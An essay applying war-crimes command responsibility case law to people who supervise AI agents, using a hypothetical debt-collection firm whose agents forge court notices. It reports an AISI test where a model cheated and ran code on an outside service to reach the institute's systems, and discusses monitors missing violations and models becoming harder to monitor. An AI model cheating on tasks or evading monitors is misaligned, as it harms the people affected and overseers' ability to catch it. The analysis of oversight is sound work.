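The private prison camp whose guards beat prisoners at night shows how the standards differ. A manager who reads the doctor's notes, which describe the beatings and name the guards, knows of the crimes. A manager who skims the notes, sees what they indicate and puts them away has consciously disregarded them. If the notes lie unopened in a tray, the manager has reason to know of the crimes, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove conscious disregard. If the camp has no doctor and the manager never visits the cells, only the "should have known" standard could apply, and it could cover a military officer in the manager's place but not the manager.

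### Blaškić, Bemba and negligence

The boundary between "had reason to know" and "should have known" was disputed for years. Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia. His trial judges held in 2000 that a diligent commander was not to blame for his ignorance, but that a commander whose ignorance came from negligence "had reason to know". They sentenced him to 45 years in prison, according to the ICTY's summary of the appeal.

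In the Čelebići appeal the following year, prosecutors similarly argued that a serious failure to obtain information should be enough. The judges rejected this after reviewing the post-war trials. They found that the remark that Karl Mummenthey had a "duty to know" about his plants was unnecessary, because the court had already established that he knew. Hermann Roechling had seen prisoners' uniforms when he inspected his works. They thought the scale and duration of the atrocities had themselves given Yamashita notice. They concluded that customary law imposed no general duty to know that would make a superior who breached it responsible for subordinates' crimes.

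This account is simpler than the cases. Yamashita's communications were so poor that inferring notice from the scale of the crimes comes close to saying that he should have known. But the judges drew a clear rule from the cases.

Blaškić relied on it in his appeal. He argued that the crimes charged all required more than negligence, and that international law had no offence of "negligent murder". The prosecution conceded that the trial judges had been wrong to equate the two standards, but said that no finding depended solely on the mistake. In 2004 the ICTY's appeal judges accepted his argument on the standard and restored the Čelebići test. They also endorsed a Rwandan appeal ruling that references to negligence in this context were likely to cause "confusion of thought". According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*, they acquitted him of numerous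 charges and imposed a new sentence of nine years. The reduction is therefore weak evidence of how much the knowledge standard mattered.

Five years later, the ICC's pre-trial judges took their definition of "should have known" from the passage of the Blaškić trial judgment that the appeal judges had corrected. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the ICC judges were interpreting different words, which the drafters of the Rome Statute had meant to be stricter on commanders. They held that a commander has an active duty to find out what his troops are doing, whether or not information about crimes is available at the time.

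Yet their examples are less demanding than their definition. They wrote that a court may consider that a commander should have known if he had general information that put him on notice and justified further inquiry. That is almost exactly the Čelebići test, so the two standards differ mainly for a superior who has had no warning.

The choice of standard can change a trial. At the end of 2012, Bemba's trial judges announced that they might judge him on what he should have known, although the charges against him were based on what he actually knew. They suspended the hearings after the defence protested, the International Justice Monitor reports.

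### What puts a supervisor on notice

According to the Čelebići judges, a warning to a commander can be general. He may have the required knowledge after hearing that some of his soldiers have a violent or unstable character, or have been drinking before a mission, even if nobody has reported a crime. The ICRC commentary that the judges cited also mentions the soldiers' training and the tactical situation.

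In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, distinguishes three ways of overseeing AI systems: auditing them before use, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Each can put a supervisor on notice of a problem.

A developer's published test results are the closest counterpart to a soldier's character. They are most informative when the tests resemble the supervisor's own work. AISI describes a cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. A supervisor who has read this and then gives a similar agent a collection target it cannot meet honestly has been warned about that combination of model and task. A general statement that a model "may behave unexpectedly"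 is not enough, because it would fit any model and so put every supervisor on notice from the first day.

It is less clear how much of this material a supervisor has to read and understand. Coco describes one view that users should have an advanced understanding of how a system works, and another that this burden is unreasonable and they need to know only what effects to expect in their setting. The second view suits an office better, because a clerk in a credit department cannot evaluate a technical report but can understand a one-page warning that the agent sometimes invents documents when it is short of time. The deployer would have to employ someone who can write that warning.

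An earlier incident is stronger evidence than a test, and Spadaro treats even a weapon's first malfunction as notice to the commander. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks argues that a commander who uses a weapon again after a known mistake can be criminally liable, but that nobody is liable for the first mistake if it was not foreseeable. Jenks adds that developers build a tolerance for risk into a system before a commander receives it, and considers whether the people who tested it should answer for dangers they should have found.

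One incident reveals more about the next when the circumstances are similar. Prosecutors in the Bemba case pointed to crimes in earlier operations, and the pre-trial judges checked whether the same troops had taken part. One battalion had served in both the 2001 and the 2002–2003 interventions in the Central African Republic, but under different commanders. The comparison is often easier with software. Two copies of a model with the same instructions and tools are more alike than any two soldiers, so a forgery by one agent is a warning about all its copies. The warning is somewhat weaker after the developer replaces the model.

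Notice can also come from people. In a ruling collected by the Case Matrix Network, judges relied on a telephone call in which the American diplomat Prudence Bushnell told the Rwandan general Augustin Bizimungu about crimes. An office supervisor might get a similar call from a colleague, or from a debtor asking about a letter from a nonexistent court. Such a call is more useful than most automatic alerts because it identifies a particular document.

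A warning gives a supervisor reason to know only if it is available to the supervisor. If alerts go only to the IT security team, in a system the supervisor cannot open, they may put the head of security on notice but give the supervisor no reason to know. An employer could therefore keep a supervisor ignorant by sending the alerts elsewhere.

### A known tendency and a coming offence

The example of the violent soldier suggests that a known tendency can be enough to meet the knowledge test. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, by Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), argues that the Blaškić appeal judgment rejected this kind of reasoning, because knowing what a system could do is different from having information about actual offences.

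This goes too far. The quoted words, that knowledge of "any kind of risk" does not suffice, do not appear in the appeal judges' discussion of "had reason to know". In that discussion, the judges rejected liability for negligently failing to acquire information and kept the Čelebići test, under which a soldier's character can be sufficient warning. Knowing that an agent can forge a document is indeed too little, since any clerk could do the same. But knowing that it has repeatedly forged documents under the same conditions is much closer to knowing that a soldier is violent.

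Knowing of a tendency to offend is still not the same as knowing of an offence. In discussing whether Bemba had intended the crimes, the ICC's pre-trial judges wrote that crimes in earlier operations did not mean that others would certainly follow. That remark concerned intent, which requires near certainty, so it does not settle what command responsibility requires. On command responsibility, the judges wrote that a failure to punish past crimes by the same subordinates may indicate future risk. They cited a Sierra Leone judgment under which knowing about past offences and leaving them unpunished does not by itself show that a superior knew of future ones, but may be alarming enough to require further inquiry.

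Someone who knows of a general danger may discover a specific one by inquiring further. The judges who tried Clément Kayishema, a Rwandan prefect, found that he knew or had reason to know of a coming massacre at Mubuga Church. They relied partly on attacks against Tutsi throughout the country, but they also had evidence that, after talking to Kayishema, the local priest had refused the refugees water and told them that they were about to die. Malik and colleagues warn, more convincingly, that an AI system acting at machine speed may give no such sign before the harm occurs. In that case, further inquiry may yield only a better estimate of how often the agents break the law.

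### Ten violations a day

Suppose a debt-collection company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, and in 0.1% of tasks an agent breaks the law, for example by forging a court notice. The expected number of violations is 10,000 × 0.001, or 10 a day. If the tasks are independent, the chance of a day with no violations is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Each morning, the supervisor can be almost certain that agents will break the law that day, but cannot predict in which tasks.

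Independence is a strong assumption. If a faulty instruction caused 1,000 violations on one day in every hundred and none on the others, the average would still be 10 a day. A supervisor should therefore look at how violations are distributed across days as well as at the average.

One could argue that near certainty counts as knowledge. A commander can be liable without knowing exactly which soldiers commit the crimes, and a shopkeeper who sells a thousand bottles knowing that one is poisoned cannot defend himself by saying he did not know which customer would die.

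The problem with this argument is that it makes knowledge depend on how many tasks the agents perform. A small firm that uses the same agents for 100 tasks a day has only about a 10% chance of a violation on any given day. Its supervisor would not "know" that an offence was coming, while the large company's supervisor would, even though the agents are equally likely to commit a violation on each task. Similarly, a general with enough soldiers can be certain that some will commit a crime this year, but the Manila commission thought it absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers committed murder.

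A court would therefore probably treat the violation rate as a reason to know, not as actual knowledge of the forgeries. The supervisor should still respond to it. The supervisor cannot stop the forged notice in task 6,412 without knowing about it, but can require a person to approve every letter that mentions a court. The main difference between the poisoned bottles and the general's army is that the shopkeeper can simply stop selling the bottles.

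### What an alert is worth

Suppose the company adds a monitor, a second program that checks every task. It catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful tasks. On an average day, it produces these results (rounded).

| | Violations | Lawful tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, are correct, because lawful tasks are so much more common than violations that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts. The monitor is still useful, since an alert raises the chance of a violation from 0.1% to about 8%. But the share of correct alerts falls as the agents improve. With one violation a day instead of ten, it would be below 1%.

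Checking 109 alerts at five minutes each takes about nine hours, so a supervisor who does nothing else will still not quite finish in a normal working day.

The following table applies the four standards to a supervisor who knows only the violation rate, and then to one who receives the alerts.

| Standard | Knows the 0.1% rate | Receives 109 alerts, about 8% of them right |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Probably not met, because no offence has been identified | Not met by an alert alone; met once the supervisor opens a correct one and recognises the forgery |
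| Conscious disregard | Arguably met if the rate comes from the company's own agents and the supervisor ignores it; probably not if it comes from a developer's tests on other work | Not met by dismissing one alert; probably met by discarding all of them while knowing how accurate the monitor is |
| Had reason to know | Met if the rate applies to this kind of work, since it shows a need to investigate | Met, even if the supervisor leaves the alerts unopened |
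| Should have known | Met, and could also be met if the supervisor carelessly failed to learn the rate | Met, and could also be met if the supervisor carelessly went without a monitor |

The entries on conscious disregard depend on whether a court considers the alerts individually or together. Eleven out of twelve alerts are false, so a single alert does not clearly indicate a violation. But a day's alerts almost certainly include several real violations, so a supervisor who deletes them all has ignored much clearer information than one who misjudges a single alert.

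A supervisor who meets the knowledge standard may still not be liable, since reading the alerts may be all that can reasonably be expected. For example, a supervisor who has checked every alert has no particular reason to suspect the task with the tenth violation, which the monitor misses, although the violation rate still suggests that some violations go undetected. Even the Blaškić trial judges, who wanted the stricter standard, would have excused a commander who remained ignorant despite due diligence.

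### Monitoring is becoming harder

In practice, a supervisor rarely knows exactly what share of violations a monitor catches. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts its own monitor detected as a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some. A day without alerts is therefore weak evidence that no violations occurred.

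The catch rate may also fall as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than expected.

One of these properties concerns the reasoning a model writes out while it works, which a monitor can read for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. The results indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. Both measures are imperfect, and neither shows how often an office agent will hide something.

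If the company's monitor caught only half the violations, each day it would produce 5 correct alerts and 100 false ones, and miss 5 violations. Under any test that depends on available information, the supervisor would be responsible for less, although the debtors would be in more danger. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in what AI can do must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Command responsibility makes no such demand of developers and holds superiors responsible according to what they could find out.

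### The incentive to remain ignorant

Under the tribunals' standard, information that nobody collects cannot put anyone on notice. The Čelebići judges accepted this, writing that a commander's failure to set up a monitoring system might lead to military discipline but not necessarily to criminal liability. Offices have no military discipline, so a civilian rule with the same standard would leave the matter to the employer, who may have decided against monitoring.

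The judges made an exception under which a court may presume knowledge if a superior had the means to find out and "deliberately refrained from doing so". But it is hard to prove why a company did not look. Suppose the debt-collection company tries the monitor for a week, finds that the alerts take nine hours a day to check, and switches it off. It can say that it wanted to save money, which may well be true. The week's alerts would still count against it, because they gave it reason to know. A competitor that never tried a monitor would be harder to convict, because it has no such record.

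Article 28(b) gives civilians even more reason not to look, since it is difficult to consciously disregard an alert that one has never opened.

A supervisor can also be partly ignorant. Before Bemba's trial, the International Justice Monitor (2010) expected his lawyers to argue that he had met his duty to know by receiving regular field reports, which lacked details of the alleged crimes. A company could similarly keep a supervisor partly ignorant with a daily summary that shows how much money the agents collected and how many letters they sent, but not what the letters said.

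Adjusting a monitor to raise fewer alerts is harder to judge, because there are good reasons to do it. AISI repeatedly adjusted its cheating monitor to reduce false alarms, but it also tested the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed. A company that only makes the adjustments gets fewer alerts but cannot tell whether its agents are behaving any better.

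A duty to seek information gives commanders much less reason to stay ignorant. Under the ICC judges' reading of "should have known", a commander who never asked is no safer from liability than one who asked and ignored the answer. If the same standard applied to civilians, a company that had no monitor on its agents could not use its lack of records as a defense.

A court would still have to decide what a reasonable search would have found. Suppose the duty is to read 100 randomly chosen tasks a day. If 0.1% of tasks contain a violation, the chance of finding at least one in a day's sample is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Over thirty days, or 3,000 tasks, the chance rises to about 95%. A supervisor could therefore plausibly claim that the checks would have revealed nothing after skipping them for a day, but not after skipping them for a month.

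A vague duty to "stay informed" would be unfair for a different reason, because among 109 alerts a day there will nearly always be one that somebody should have read sooner, and it will look obvious after the harm has occurred. Lawmakers could avoid this by listing what the supervisor must do, such as opening the most serious alerts within an hour, reading a daily sample, and following up complaints from debtors and colleagues. The deployer would have to provide the monitor, the access and enough working time. A supervisor who did everything on the list would not be liable for missing the tenth violation.

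Even a good search can find only violations that leave a trace. Anyone who reads a forged court notice can see what is wrong with it, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. But if an agent uses a password it found to enter a debtor's account and then sends an ordinary reminder, the reminder looks harmless. The supervisor could discover that violation only from a record of the agent's actions, and only if the employer had decided beforehand to keep one.

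## The duty to prevent, punish and report, and the question of causation

A supervisor who can stop an AI agent and has reason to suspect it must still decide what to do. Under command responsibility, a superior must take all necessary and reasonable measures. The extent of that duty was the main issue in Jean-Pierre Bemba's appeal against his conviction at the ICC.

### Three duties and their limits

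Article 28 requires a superior to prevent crimes, repress them, or submit the matter to the competent authorities for investigation and prosecution, but the superior cannot choose among these duties. The Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes the ICC's pre-trial judges, who linked the three duties to the periods before, during and after a crime. They held that a superior cannot make up for failing to prevent a crime by reporting it later. An officer who hears of a planned massacre on Monday, does nothing, and has the killers arrested on Wednesday is still liable for failing to prevent it.

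To "repress" a crime covers more than punishing it. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that Bemba's trial judges defined the word with terms such as "restrain" and "keep or hold back". This makes the duty easier to apply to machines, because a person can restrain a machine without being able to punish it.

Superiors with disciplinary powers must use them to punish offenders, and those without must report the crime to someone who has them. A report to an authority that cannot investigate properly will probably not be enough. The penalty must also fit the crime. In the case of the commander Enver Hadžihasanović, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held in 2008 that disciplinary detention of at most 60 days was too little on its own for murder and cruel treatment of prisoners, but was sufficient together with a report to the local prosecutor.

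All three duties require only measures that are necessary and within the superior's power. Some civilian regulators similarly ask managers to take "reasonable steps".

### The Bemba case

Bemba founded and led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a political party with its own army in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of Congo. In October 2002 his troops entered the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, put down a rebellion led by General François Bozizé. They stayed until March 2003, and during that time they murdered, raped and pillaged.

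Bemba responded to reports of these crimes. According to the ICC Appeals Chamber's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), he set up an inquiry and a commission, and a court-martial sat at Gbadolite, in the Congo. He gave a speech to his troops in November 2002 and met Patassé and the United Nations representative, General Cissé. He also wrote to Cissé and to the president of an international human rights federation.

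The trial judges thought this was far too little for a man with his powers. Bemba controlled the MLC's money, could start inquiries and courts-martial, and eventually ordered the withdrawal. The judges found his measures limited in "mandate, execution, and/or results" and concluded that he mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They said he should, among other things, have moved his troops to keep them away from civilians. They convicted him unanimously on 21 March 2016, and he was serving an 18-year sentence when the appeal succeeded, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber*.

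On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges reversed Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. The majority discontinued the case for some of the crimes because they lay outside the charges. It acquitted him of the rest because the trial judges had made serious errors in assessing the measures he took to prevent and punish crimes.

One of these errors, the majority held, was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. A witness had said that MLC investigators depended on the Central African authorities for access, movement and contact with civilians. The majority accepted that Bemba could still have investigated to some extent, but thought the trial judges had overestimated what he could do. The trial judges had also found that he made no effort to refer the crimes to the Central African authorities, without addressing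 his statement that he had written to the country's prime minister to ask for an international inquiry. The prosecution had not disputed at trial that he sent the letter.

The majority also held that a wish to protect the MLC's reputation did not make a measure inadequate, and that Bemba was not automatically to blame for the failings of an inquiry he had set up but did not take part in. In its view, the trial judges should have asked whether the failings were serious, whether he knew of them, whether anyone could have corrected them, and whether he had the authority to correct them. They also should not have relied on the possibility of moving the troops, because nobody had properly told Bemba before the trial that he would have to answer that point.

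The majority allowed commanders to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of possible measures. A commander may choose the measure that disrupts an operation least, as long as it can reasonably be expected to work. A court must identify what the commander should have done in the actual situation, and may not simply compare the crimes with a list of possible measures.

The two dissenters, Judges Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, would have confirmed the conviction. In their dissenting opinion (ICC, 2018), they disagreed with the majority about both the charges and the measures. One contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objects that the majority set the bar "quite low", although the words "all" and "necessary" call for high expectations of a commander.

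The majority's points about the letter and the lack of notice, which concern the fairness of the trial, are well founded. Its argument from distance is weaker. Being in another country made it harder for Bemba to interview witnesses, but he could still give his troops orders, including the order to go home. The majority also reasoned that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might have been enough to stop 20, and that the trial judges had established comparatively few. But what Bemba should have done in 2002 depended on what he knew or should have known then, as the majority itself said elsewhere, and the number of crimes prosecutors could prove fourteen years later is a poor measure of that.

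The acquittal did not mean that no crimes were committed. In *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji*, Eboe-Osuji (2018) wrote that there was ample evidence of what the victims had suffered, and that the question was whether Bemba was criminally responsible for it. He agreed only with the "essence" of the majority's reasons, so the judgment is a weak precedent on how much a distant superior must do.

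### Measures for an agent's supervisor

*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) derives three requirements for autonomous weapons from a commander's duties. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to their forces. They must be able to limit at least when and where it operates. They must also be able to investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller's example is a weapon that destroys tanks but mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks. If enemy jamming might cut off contact, the commander should decide beforehand whether the weapon carries on or stops.

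For an agent that chases unpaid invoices, limits on time and space would mean limits on its working hours, the systems it may enter and the number of letters it may send. An employer could prepare for lost contact by having the agent stop each evening unless someone confirms having read a sample of the day's work. The table groups the possible measures by stage and by who can usually take them.

| Stage | Measures a supervisor can usually take | Measures that need the employer or developer |
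|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Read the warnings about known failures, give the agent a narrow goal, and try it on a few invoices | Test the agent on the company's own work, restrict its passwords, and provide a working stop button |
| During operation | Read samples and alerts, require approval for risky letters, and pause the agent | Block outgoing mail, revoke accounts, and cut the connection to the model |
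| After harm | Keep the agent suspended, preserve its records, and report what happened | Find the cause, repair the agent, notify the people affected, and investigate staff |

Because the law expects only what is within a person's power, a supervisor who lacks the employer's powers should not be held responsible for what is listed in the right-hand column, except for failing to ask. Miller similarly divides responsibility between levels of command. If a senior officer gives a junior officer a false account of a weapon's reliability, the senior officer may be at fault for poor training, while the junior officer may be at fault only if they should have known better.

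Buchan and Tsagourias expect a commander to understand a weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law, and to intervene if it does not. They do not expect the commander to check every line of code or predict everything the weapon will do. They add that a commander who lets software updates install automatically must restrict them to updates that cannot compromise this confidence or the ability to intervene. An office has the same problem when a developer replaces the model behind an agent, since the agent may no longer behave as it did in earlier tests.

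Once an agent has started to break the law, the Bemba majority's approach would let its supervisor consider the disadvantages of stopping it. Suppose the employee in the credit department finds one forged court notice on Saturday. Halting all twenty agents would certainly work, but blocking every letter that mentions a court might be enough and would let the lawful reminders continue. If the agents then sent threats in a bailiff's name, the employee could no longer reasonably expect the narrower measure to work and would have to halt the agents.

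Sometimes no one can stop the system. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander who cannot reach a cyber weapon inside an enemy network may need to warn the enemy. An employer that has lost control of its agents could at least warn the debtors to ignore any court notice from the company.

### Investigating the first malfunction

Miller holds that a malfunction can be unforeseeable only the first time, which fits Spadaro's point that a malfunction puts everyone involved on notice. A commander who then neither investigates nor changes anything may be criminally liable for the next malfunction.

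It is not always clear what counts as the same malfunction. If an agent forges a court notice in March and uses a stolen password to break into an account in June, the forgery may have given little warning of the break-in. But an investigation in March might have found that the agent would try almost anything once it fell behind its collection target, which would have made the break-in much easier to foresee. A supervisor who skips the investigation should not benefit from the apparent difference between the two incidents.

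An investigation may fail to find a cause because people often cannot reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did. Miller thinks a commander would then have to restrict the weapon severely or give it up. For office agents, restriction will often be enough. An employer who does not know why an agent forged a notice can still stop it from sending letters without approval.

### What replaces punishment

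An AI agent cannot be arrested as a soldier can. Spadaro thinks this rules out treating machines as subordinates under existing law. Effective control means the ability to carry out a superior's duties, and a superior could never punish a machine or refer it to a prosecutor, so the superior would not have effective control over it.

The objection is weaker against the duty to prevent, but Spadaro's point about the duties to punish and report still holds because nobody can punish a machine. The Guide to Humanitarian Law cites the Rwandan colonel Théoneste Bagosora, whose senior position let him report incidents and trigger investigations even if he could not impose penalties directly. In his case, however, somebody else could punish the offenders he could have reported.

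A new civilian rule could replace punishment with measures that serve some of the same aims. Punishment is commonly meant to deter, incapacitate, rehabilitate and express that the offender deserves blame. Spadaro thinks that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves hardly any of these aims, but this seems too strong. Withdrawing an agent is enough to incapacitate it, because it can then no longer forge anything. Retraining it may achieve the aim of rehabilitation, though somebody would have to recreate the conditions of the original forgery to check that the agent no longer responds in the same way.

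Neither measure deters other agents. Disclosure can partly make up for this, because a developer that learns of a fault can correct it in every copy of the model. A report about an agent could therefore protect the customers of every company that uses the same one, whereas a report about a violent soldier usually helps only the people that soldier might harm. The supervisor should therefore report to the employer, and the employer to the developer, any responsible regulator and the debtors.

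Blame is harder to replace. If a manager removed the supervisor's power to stop the agent, or an engineer hid a bad test result, the employer can discipline them or refer them to the authorities. But sometimes nobody has done anything wrong, and an employer under pressure to punish someone may punish whichever clerk was on duty.

The duties to prevent harm and to repress it, meaning to stop harm already under way, apply almost unchanged when the subordinates are AI agents instead of soldiers. The duty to punish becomes a duty to withdraw the agent, repair it, disclose what happened and refer any people at fault. These measures may protect the public better than punishing a soldier does, but they give victims less satisfaction.

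### Whether the failure must cause the crime

The words "as a result of" in Article 28, read literally, require a causal link between the superior's failure and the crime. But a failure to punish or report a crime comes after the crime, so it cannot have caused it. At most, it can encourage later crimes. A causal requirement therefore makes sense mainly for the duty to prevent.

The judges in Bemba disagreed about causation. The trial judges held that a causal link exists if the crimes would not have happened without the commander's failure, but they did not treat this as the only possible test. Steiner (2016), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*, agreed with the conviction but elaborated on the words "as a result of". According to Buchan and Tsagourias, she and the two dissenters on appeal accepted a "high probability" that the crimes would not have happened if Bemba had done his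 duty. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison (2018), in *Separate opinion*, rejected the need for any causal link. The appeal was decided on the measures Bemba took, so the acquittal did not settle the causation question.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders who had enough control to prevent a crime, and did not, are connected to it by that failure alone. They also cite the French text of Article 28, which has no equivalent of "as a result of" and refers to a superior who has not exercised proper control. A comment on the ICC Forum similarly argues that the wording does not require causation. These readings avoid a difficult inquiry into causation, but they give the words "as a result of" in the English text very little effect.

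Buchan and Tsagourias also ask how a commander who merely should have known of a genocide could have caused it, since genocide requires a specific intent. This is less of a puzzle than it seems, because a person can contribute to a crime without intending it. A caretaker who forgets to lock a door, for example, can contribute to a burglary.

### A check that works half the time

Suppose the employee in the credit department is required to check each letter before it goes out. The check takes a minute and catches half of all forged notices. The employee skips it, and one forged notice reaches a debtor. Skipping the check was clearly unreasonable, but there is an even chance that the notice would have gone out even if the employee had done it.

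| Test | Who favours it | Does the employee meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm would not have happened but for the failure | The Bemba trial judges, as one possible test | No, because nobody can prove that the check would have caught this notice |
| There was a high probability that the harm would not have happened | Steiner, Monageng and Hofmański | No, because 50% is not a high probability |
| The superior had control and failed to prevent the harm | Buchan and Tsagourias | Yes, if the employee could have run the check and stopped the notice |
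| No causal link is necessary | Van den Wyngaert and Morrison | Yes |

The answer can change if the employee skipped several checks. If five checks would each have had an independent 50% chance of catching the notice, the chance that at least one would have caught it is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, which would probably count as a high probability. But if the check misses certain forgeries because it does not recognise the format, running it five times is no better than running it once.

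If 100 forged notices went out unchecked, the check would have caught about 50 of them, and almost certainly more than 35. The employee's failure therefore caused a great deal of harm, but the chance that the check would have caught any particular notice is still only 50%. A criminal court that required proof for each notice would have to acquit the employee on all 100. A regulator that fined the company for the total harm would not need that proof.

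Strict causal tests also give employers a reason to keep poor safeguards. Skipping a check that catches 95% of forgeries could meet the high-probability test, but skipping one that catches half of them could not. A new rule could avoid this by basing liability on whether the omission substantially increased the risk. Skipping the weaker check would meet that test, because it raises the chance of a forged notice reaching the debtor from 50% to 100%. The supervisor would still not be liable for skipping a check that could not have made any difference.

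### Inheriting agents that are already running

A superior may also take over after the harm has begun. In 2003, at an earlier stage of the Hadžihasanović case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges ruled that command responsibility covers only crimes committed while the superior had control of the troops. A new commander who learns that the troops murdered prisoners last month, and does nothing about it, is therefore not liable for those murders. The judges at Nuremberg and the ICC's pre-trial judges took the same view.

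When command changes hands after a crime, there can be nobody to answer for a failure to punish it. The old commander may not have known of the crime before leaving and no longer controls the troops, while the new one knows but was not in charge at the time. Buchan and Tsagourias think the new commander should have a duty to act, because the doctrine is meant to make commanders uphold the law. They add that the problem may be common with cyber weapons, whose effects may be discovered long after an attack.

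The same could easily happen in an office, where agents may keep running after their supervisor changes jobs. Suppose a new employee takes over the twenty agents on Monday morning. Some forged notices went out on Saturday, others are waiting in the outgoing mail, and the agents are still writing more.

Under the 2003 ruling, the new employee would not answer for Saturday's notices. The unsent notices resemble an example in Buchan and Tsagourias, in which a commander inherits a logic bomb, hidden code that does damage when certain conditions are met. A commander who learns of it in time must prevent it from going off. Likewise, the new employee must stop the unsent notices after finding out about them, and has the same duty for anything the agents write from then on.

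A new supervisor needs time to find out what the agents have been doing, and it would be unfair to expect anyone to read months of records immediately. The supervisor can often pause the agents for a day to catch up, which a new commander cannot do with an army. Where a pause would be dangerous, as in a hospital, the old supervisor should stay on until the new one is ready.

A civilian rule should also deal with Saturday's notices, because a debtor may still pay a false demand next week. Whoever currently holds the post could have the duty to disclose known harm, without being liable for what happened before they arrived. The departing supervisor would have to hand over a list of running agents, unresolved alerts and past incidents. The employer could set its systems to suspend any agent whose supervisor's account closes before someone else has accepted responsibility for that agent.

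## Whether the supervisor answers for the harm or for failing to supervise

Suppose the employee in the credit department could have stopped the twenty agents, had good reason to, and let them run. A court would still have to decide whether to convict the employee of forging court notices or of supervising badly. International lawyers disagree about the same choice. Some treat command responsibility as a mode of liability, so a general who lets soldiers murder prisoners is guilty of murder. Others treat it as a separate offence of failing to supervise, so the general is guilty of neglecting a duty. According to van der Wilt's *Justice in Extreme Cases Symposium* (2021), supporters of the separate offence point to how little mens rea the doctrine requires.

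### Halilović and Orić

The idea of a separate offence gained support at the Yugoslavia tribunal after 2003, when Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen wrote in a dissent that the tribunal's statute could not have been meant to make a commander a party to a subordinate's crime. Trial judges took up the idea in the case of Sefer Halilović, a commander in the Bosnian army. According to the tribunal, prosecutors alleged that he led an operation in September 1993 during which soldiers murdered people in the villages of Grabovica and Uzdol.

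In its 2005 Halilović judgment, the ICTY held that a commander is responsible "not as though he had committed the crime himself" but for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of the subordinates' crimes. This holding did not affect the outcome. According to SENSE Centar's *Sefer Halilovic Not Guilty of Crimes in Grabovica and Uzdol*, the judges acquitted Halilović on all counts, applying the principle that a commander does not answer for people who were not under his command at the time.

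The judges found the older law divided. A 1439 order of Charles VII of France made a captain responsible for an offence as if he had committed it himself, and French, British and Canadian rules after the Second World War treated superiors much like accomplices. But the tribunal that tried the Japanese admiral Soemu Toyoda spoke of a commander who failed "in his performance of his duty". Robinson (2020), in *Exploring justice in extreme cases*, replies that all but one of the authorities the judges cited treat the doctrine as a mode of liability for the subordinates' crimes, and that the exception is arguable. Appeal judges at the Rwanda tribunal expressly rejected the view that command responsibility is a separate offence in 2012.

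The choice can affect the sentence. In 2006, trial judges convicted Naser Orić, who had commanded Bosnian forces in Srebrenica, of failing to discharge his duty as a superior, but not of the murders and cruel treatment he had failed to prevent. They sentenced him to two years in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 18 years and argued that the sentence was lower because the judges had misunderstood what kind of liability this was (Meloni 2007, *Command Responsibility*). Judges also consider a defendant's circumstances, so their view of liability may not explain the whole difference. The appeal judges acquitted Orić in 2008 for other reasons.

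The judges convicted Orić only of neglecting his duty, but they based his sentence partly on the scale and brutality of his subordinates' crimes and on the suffering of the victims and their families. Meloni also points out that a superior who neglects his troops commits no international crime unless they commit or at least attempt one, so command responsibility depends on an underlying crime even if it is called a separate offence.

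The choice also determines which offence the superior is convicted of, and the tribunals have been inconsistent about this. In the case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison in Bosnia, the appeal judges wrote that a superior is not charged with his subordinates' crimes but with failing to exercise control. Robinson points out that the same judges found Krnojelac guilty, as a superior, of murder and torture.

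### Damaška's objection and Robinson's defence

In 2001, the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška objected that a superior who carelessly fails to notice what subordinates are about to do should not be classed with murderers, torturers and rapists. Robinson quotes his complaint that the law had turned a negligent omission into "intentional criminality of the most serious nature". Many later writers consider the problem worst for genocide, because the killers must intend to destroy a group, while their commander may only have failed to find out.

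Robinson takes the objection seriously but thinks the tribunals made their position harder to defend. The tribunals accept that people are party only to crimes they contributed to, yet they convict superiors as parties without proof of any contribution. Some judges answered with arguments about the statute's wording. Others called the doctrine "sui generis", meaning in a category of its own, without explaining why that would exempt it from the principle.

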